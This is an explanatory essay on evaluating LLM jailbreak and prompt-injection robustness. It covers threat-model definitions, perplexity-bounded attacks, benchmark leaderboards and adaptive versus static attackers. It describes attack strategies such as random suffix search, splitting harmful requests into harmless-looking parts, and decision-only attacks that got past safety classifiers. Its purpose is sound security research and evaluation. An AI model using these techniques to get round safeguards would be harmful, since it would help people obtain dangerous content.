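Jailbreaks are hard to define because there is no agreed limit on what an attacker can change. Image researchers agreed to limit changes to the pixels, since replacing a picture of a cat with one of a dog would prove nothing. There is no similar reason to limit the prompt, because a chatbot should refuse a harmful request in any wording. But without a limit, getting a model to repeat a harmful passage that the user has just typed also counts as a jailbreak, even though the user learns nothing from the reply.

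The missing bound also makes the problem harder to solve. Nobody can list every possible jailbreak, so defenders can't construct a proof like SAFER's. Rando and colleagues say that defenders instead rely on ad hoc methods such as training on known attacks and adding filters.

Evaluation is harder partly because judges make mistakes and partly because companies often update their models without saying so. Even a known update can leave a result out of date. In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, one that works on a wide range of harmful requests. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but a configuration problem prevented the institute from checking the final version.

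Prompt injections are easier to score than jailbreaks, because an agent either sends the attacker an email or doesn't. But the tester has to build a realistic environment with working tools, which takes a lot of work.

Rando and colleagues advise researchers to state whether a paper is about real-world security or scientific understanding. This division is simpler than Chen and colleagues' four purposes. A security paper can be useful even if it defines harm loosely, as long as the danger is clear and immediate. A scientific paper should study a formal problem on which others can measure progress.

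The essay *Do not write jailbreak papers* objects to papers that study neither realistic attacks nor small well-defined problems. Its typical example is a variation on a known attack that raises the success rate by 5% on models already known to be vulnerable. Such papers continue, with chatbots, the arms race that Chen and colleagues criticised. Some colleagues replied that even incremental papers bring people into the field and build knowledge that may lead to a breakthrough.

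### Problems small enough to measure

Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, propose several small, well-defined problems. One is to test whether an attack can make a model produce a slur. A program can check this by searching the answer for listed words, so nobody has to judge, for example, whether a set of dangerous instructions would work. Another is to give the model a secret key and test whether an attacker can extract it. They also favour public leaderboards and want companies to keep fixed versions of their models available.

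A model might reveal the secret key backwards or one character at a time, and a simple search of the answer would miss that. The tester can avoid this problem by asking the attacker to submit the key and checking whether it is correct. But the key is one exact string, and dangerous knowledge can take many forms, so a model that keeps the key secret may still explain how to make a weapon.

A different approach keeps harmful requests as the target but limits the attacker's wording. Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2024), in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, based their limit on how unusual a prompt looks. They used a trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of text and code to count how often one token follows another. If P(b | a) is the estimated probability that token b follows token a, the perplexity of eight tokens w₁ to w₈ is

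[1/P(w₂ | w₁) × 1/P(w₃ | w₂) × … × 1/P(w₈ | w₇)]^(1/7).

The attacker has to keep perplexity below 38,276 throughout the prompt, a limit that 99.9% of ordinary prompts meet. The limit is loose enough to allow some very odd pairs of tokens. Suppose each ordinary pair has a probability of 1 in 100 and each very odd pair a probability of 1 in a billion. Eight tokens with five ordinary pairs and two odd ones have a perplexity of 10,000, which is within the limit. Replacing another ordinary pair with an odd one raises the perplexity to 100,000 and exceeds it.

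Boreiko and colleagues adapted five attacks to this limit and tested them on ten open models. The strongest attack searches at random for a string of characters to add to the request. The limit lowered its average success rate from 89% to 82%. GCG's success rate fell from 28% to 24%, and the rate for an attack that has another model rewrite the request stayed at 13%. They also reported how much computing each attack used.

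The limit allows a fairer comparison, but it excludes strange rather than dangerous wording. A role-play in fluent English passes easily, and the test does not cover attacks spread over several messages. Boreiko and colleagues note a similar drawback in image research, where early agreement on the pixel cap brought significant progress but held back work on other kinds of attack. Rando and colleagues are less positive about that history and point out that even the capped problem remains largely unsolved.

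*Claudini* (2026) gives some evidence that progress on an artificial task can carry over to a more realistic one. In the study, AI agents wrote and improved attack programs, which were all compared using the same amount of computing. The programs had to make small models produce random sequences of tokens, so they couldn't succeed by exploiting the meaning of the text. The best program succeeded in every test against MetaSecAlign, the model trained to ignore injected instructions, although the agents had not developed the program on that model. The best earlier automated method succeeded in 82% of tests.

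This is encouraging for Schwinn and colleagues' approach, but the second task was still simple. The injected instruction asked for a single word, and the attacker had the model's weights. The result doesn't show how often the same program would make a working agent leak private data.

A measurable objective can also mislead researchers who check it only on the cases they used for practice. In another *Claudini* experiment, against a safety filter, one older method came very close to its objective on the practice request but succeeded on only 30% of new requests. The best new program was further from the objective on the practice request but succeeded on 80% of new ones.

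### What a comparable test leaves out

Other researchers study realistic attacks but try to standardise the test. *SoK* proposes the Security Cube framework and uses it to evaluate 13 attacks, 5 defences and 4 judges with 14 measures. Scoring every pairing of attack and defence with every judge would produce 260 results for each model, before choosing among the measures. The framework covers much more than a single success rate, but repeating the evaluation whenever a model changes takes a lot of work.

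Standardising the attacks isn't enough to make scores comparable. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) acknowledges that other choices in the procedure could still affect the results, even after earlier work on classifying and selecting attacks. A difference between two systems' scores might therefore come from the evaluation instead of their robustness.

FAR.AI, a non-profit research organisation, used the same fixed attacks on every model so that the results could be compared. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) assembled 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly adapted from public sources, which combine into more than 100 million attacks. They tested 1,000 random combinations and 500 expert-guided ones on requests about weapons and cyberattacks. A jailbreak counted as universal if it succeeded on more than 75% of the requests in at least one of five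 areas. The table shows the results from July 2026, with the lower bound on cost from *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026).

| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random combinations | In 500 expert-guided combinations | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Above $14,000 |
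| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Above $14,000 |

The test clearly separates the weaker models from the stronger ones. Skill also makes a large difference, even with fixed attacks. Expert guidance raised the share of universal jailbreaks from 6.3% to 77% on Grok 4.5 and from 1.8% to 46% on Gemini 3.1 Pro.

The two zeros are harder to interpret. If none of 1,000 random combinations works, about 0.3% of the whole pool, or some 300,000 attacks, could still work. Timm and colleagues also left out every method that repeatedly queries the model and changes the attack in response, which is the kind of attack that broke twelve published defences. They plan to add such methods later.

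GPT-5.5 shows how much this omission may matter. Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreak for it with either set of attacks, but experts at the UK AI Security Institute had made one in six hours. Method may not explain all of the difference, because OpenAI had updated the safeguards after the institute's test.

Timm and colleagues claim only that a model that fails their test lacks protection that other companies already provide. They don't claim that a model that passes is secure, so a static test can support their conclusion.

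### Whether newer models are harder to attack

Rando and colleagues also discuss several objections to their pessimism, including that the problems only look harder because researchers have moved from toy problems to real security. This objection has some force, since Gilmer and colleagues found no real attacker who needed an undetectable change. Rando and colleagues answer that researchers who can't solve small, formal problems have little hope of solving larger, vaguer ones. But a company may be able to reduce harm without solving either kind of problem.

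Another objection is that jailbreaks should be easier to prevent than adversarial images, because a chatbot should never give instructions for explosives, whereas a classifier has to label some pictures "cat" and not others. But an attacker can split a harmful request into questions that each look harmless, so the model can't simply refuse one recognisable kind of answer.

The best-supported objection is that newer models are harder to attack. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two systems released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a public jailbreak for the first, but more than seven hours to develop a new one for the second. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) used 7,826 harmful requests. Both models resisted most attacks and almost completely resisted fixed ways of disguising a request. Most of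 the remaining successes came from adaptive attacks.

Rando and colleagues reply that average resistance may have improved while worst-case resistance has barely changed. Suppose random attempts succeed 20% of the time against an old model and 0.1% of the time against a new one. Average resistance has improved 200-fold, but an attacker who makes 3,000 independent attempts still has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. The institute found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested, which fits this pattern.

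Whether the worst case has improved depends on how one measures it. Experts could break both systems in the institute's comparison, but the second took about 40 times as long. Effort seems the better measure of progress, because a yes-or-no score can't show any improvement until the defence is perfect. But the effort may be needed only once, because after somebody publishes a universal jailbreak, people who could never have found it can use it until the developer blocks it.

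The institute also found much less improvement outside biological misuse, and little for models whose weights anyone can download. General ability explained only about 10% of the variation in robustness between models. The institute attributes the differences mainly to how much work companies put into their safeguards, so a newer or more capable model isn't necessarily harder to attack.

Much of that work has gone into layered safeguards, such as separate filters for the user's request and the model's answer. If three layers each stop 90% of attacks and fail independently, 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1% of attacks get through, but if the same attacks fool all three, 10% get through. Timm and colleagues therefore recommend filters that work independently of one another.

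Rando and colleagues accept that layers protect users but object that complex and secret systems are harder for outsiders to test. An outsider who sees only the final refusal can't tell whether the layers fail independently or share a weakness. In the example, the share of successful attacks differs by a factor of 100 between these two cases.

### Which attacker to test against

Critics of both kinds of research want more realistic attackers. Chen and colleagues want attackers who see only a classifier's final decisions, while Nasr and colleagues want attackers who know exactly how a chatbot's defence works. Both are right, even though they seem to ask for opposite things, because they are testing different claims.

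Chen and colleagues' attacker helps to estimate likely harm. If attackers of type i make nᵢ attempts, succeed with probability sᵢ and cause harm hᵢ each time they succeed, the expected harm is

H = Σᵢ nᵢ × sᵢ × hᵢ.

Suppose a spam filter faces 9,900 simple attempts a year, of which 1% succeed, and 100 attempts by experts who have studied it closely, of which 90% succeed. Then 99 + 90 = 189 messages get through, and the filter stops about 98% of the attempts. A tester who assumed that every attacker was an expert would predict 9,000 successes and greatly overestimate the harm.

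Nasr and colleagues' attacker tests a claim of security. If the designer says that the filter withstands determined attackers, the 9,900 simple attempts are irrelevant and the experts' 90% success rate refutes the claim, although the filter is still useful.

The two tests become more alike when a single successful attack can do great harm. One more spam message does little harm, but one set of working instructions for a biological weapon might do more than all the attacks the system stopped would have done. In cases like the second, the estimate of harm depends mainly on the most capable attackers, even if they are rare.

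An estimate of harm also depends on evidence about real attackers, which is scarce, and the estimate needs updating as they change their methods. An attacker who sees only a system's decisions can still be strong. The UK AI Security Institute built an automated attack that got past Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, a strong set of filters, using only information about whether the system blocked each input.

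The right test therefore depends on the claim:

| Claim | Attacker to use | What to report |
|---|---|---|
| This filter stops most of the abuse it receives | A mix of attackers like the real ones, with the access they have | Expected number of successes and the harm they do |
| This defence withstands determined attackers | People and programs that know the design and adapt to it | Whether they broke it, and with how much effort |
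| This attack is better than that one | Both attacks under the same limits, on the same fixed model | Success rate for equal effort |
| This model lacks standard protection | A fixed set of well-known attacks | Which attacks succeed |

Qi et al. (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, reached a similar conclusion about models whose weights anyone can download. They found that tests can easily make the safeguards look more durable than they are, and they advise researchers to limit their claims to well-defined attackers they have examined rigorously. A designer who has tested a defence only against people sending ordinary prompts can claim that it resists them, but not that it would resist an attacker who can retrain the model.
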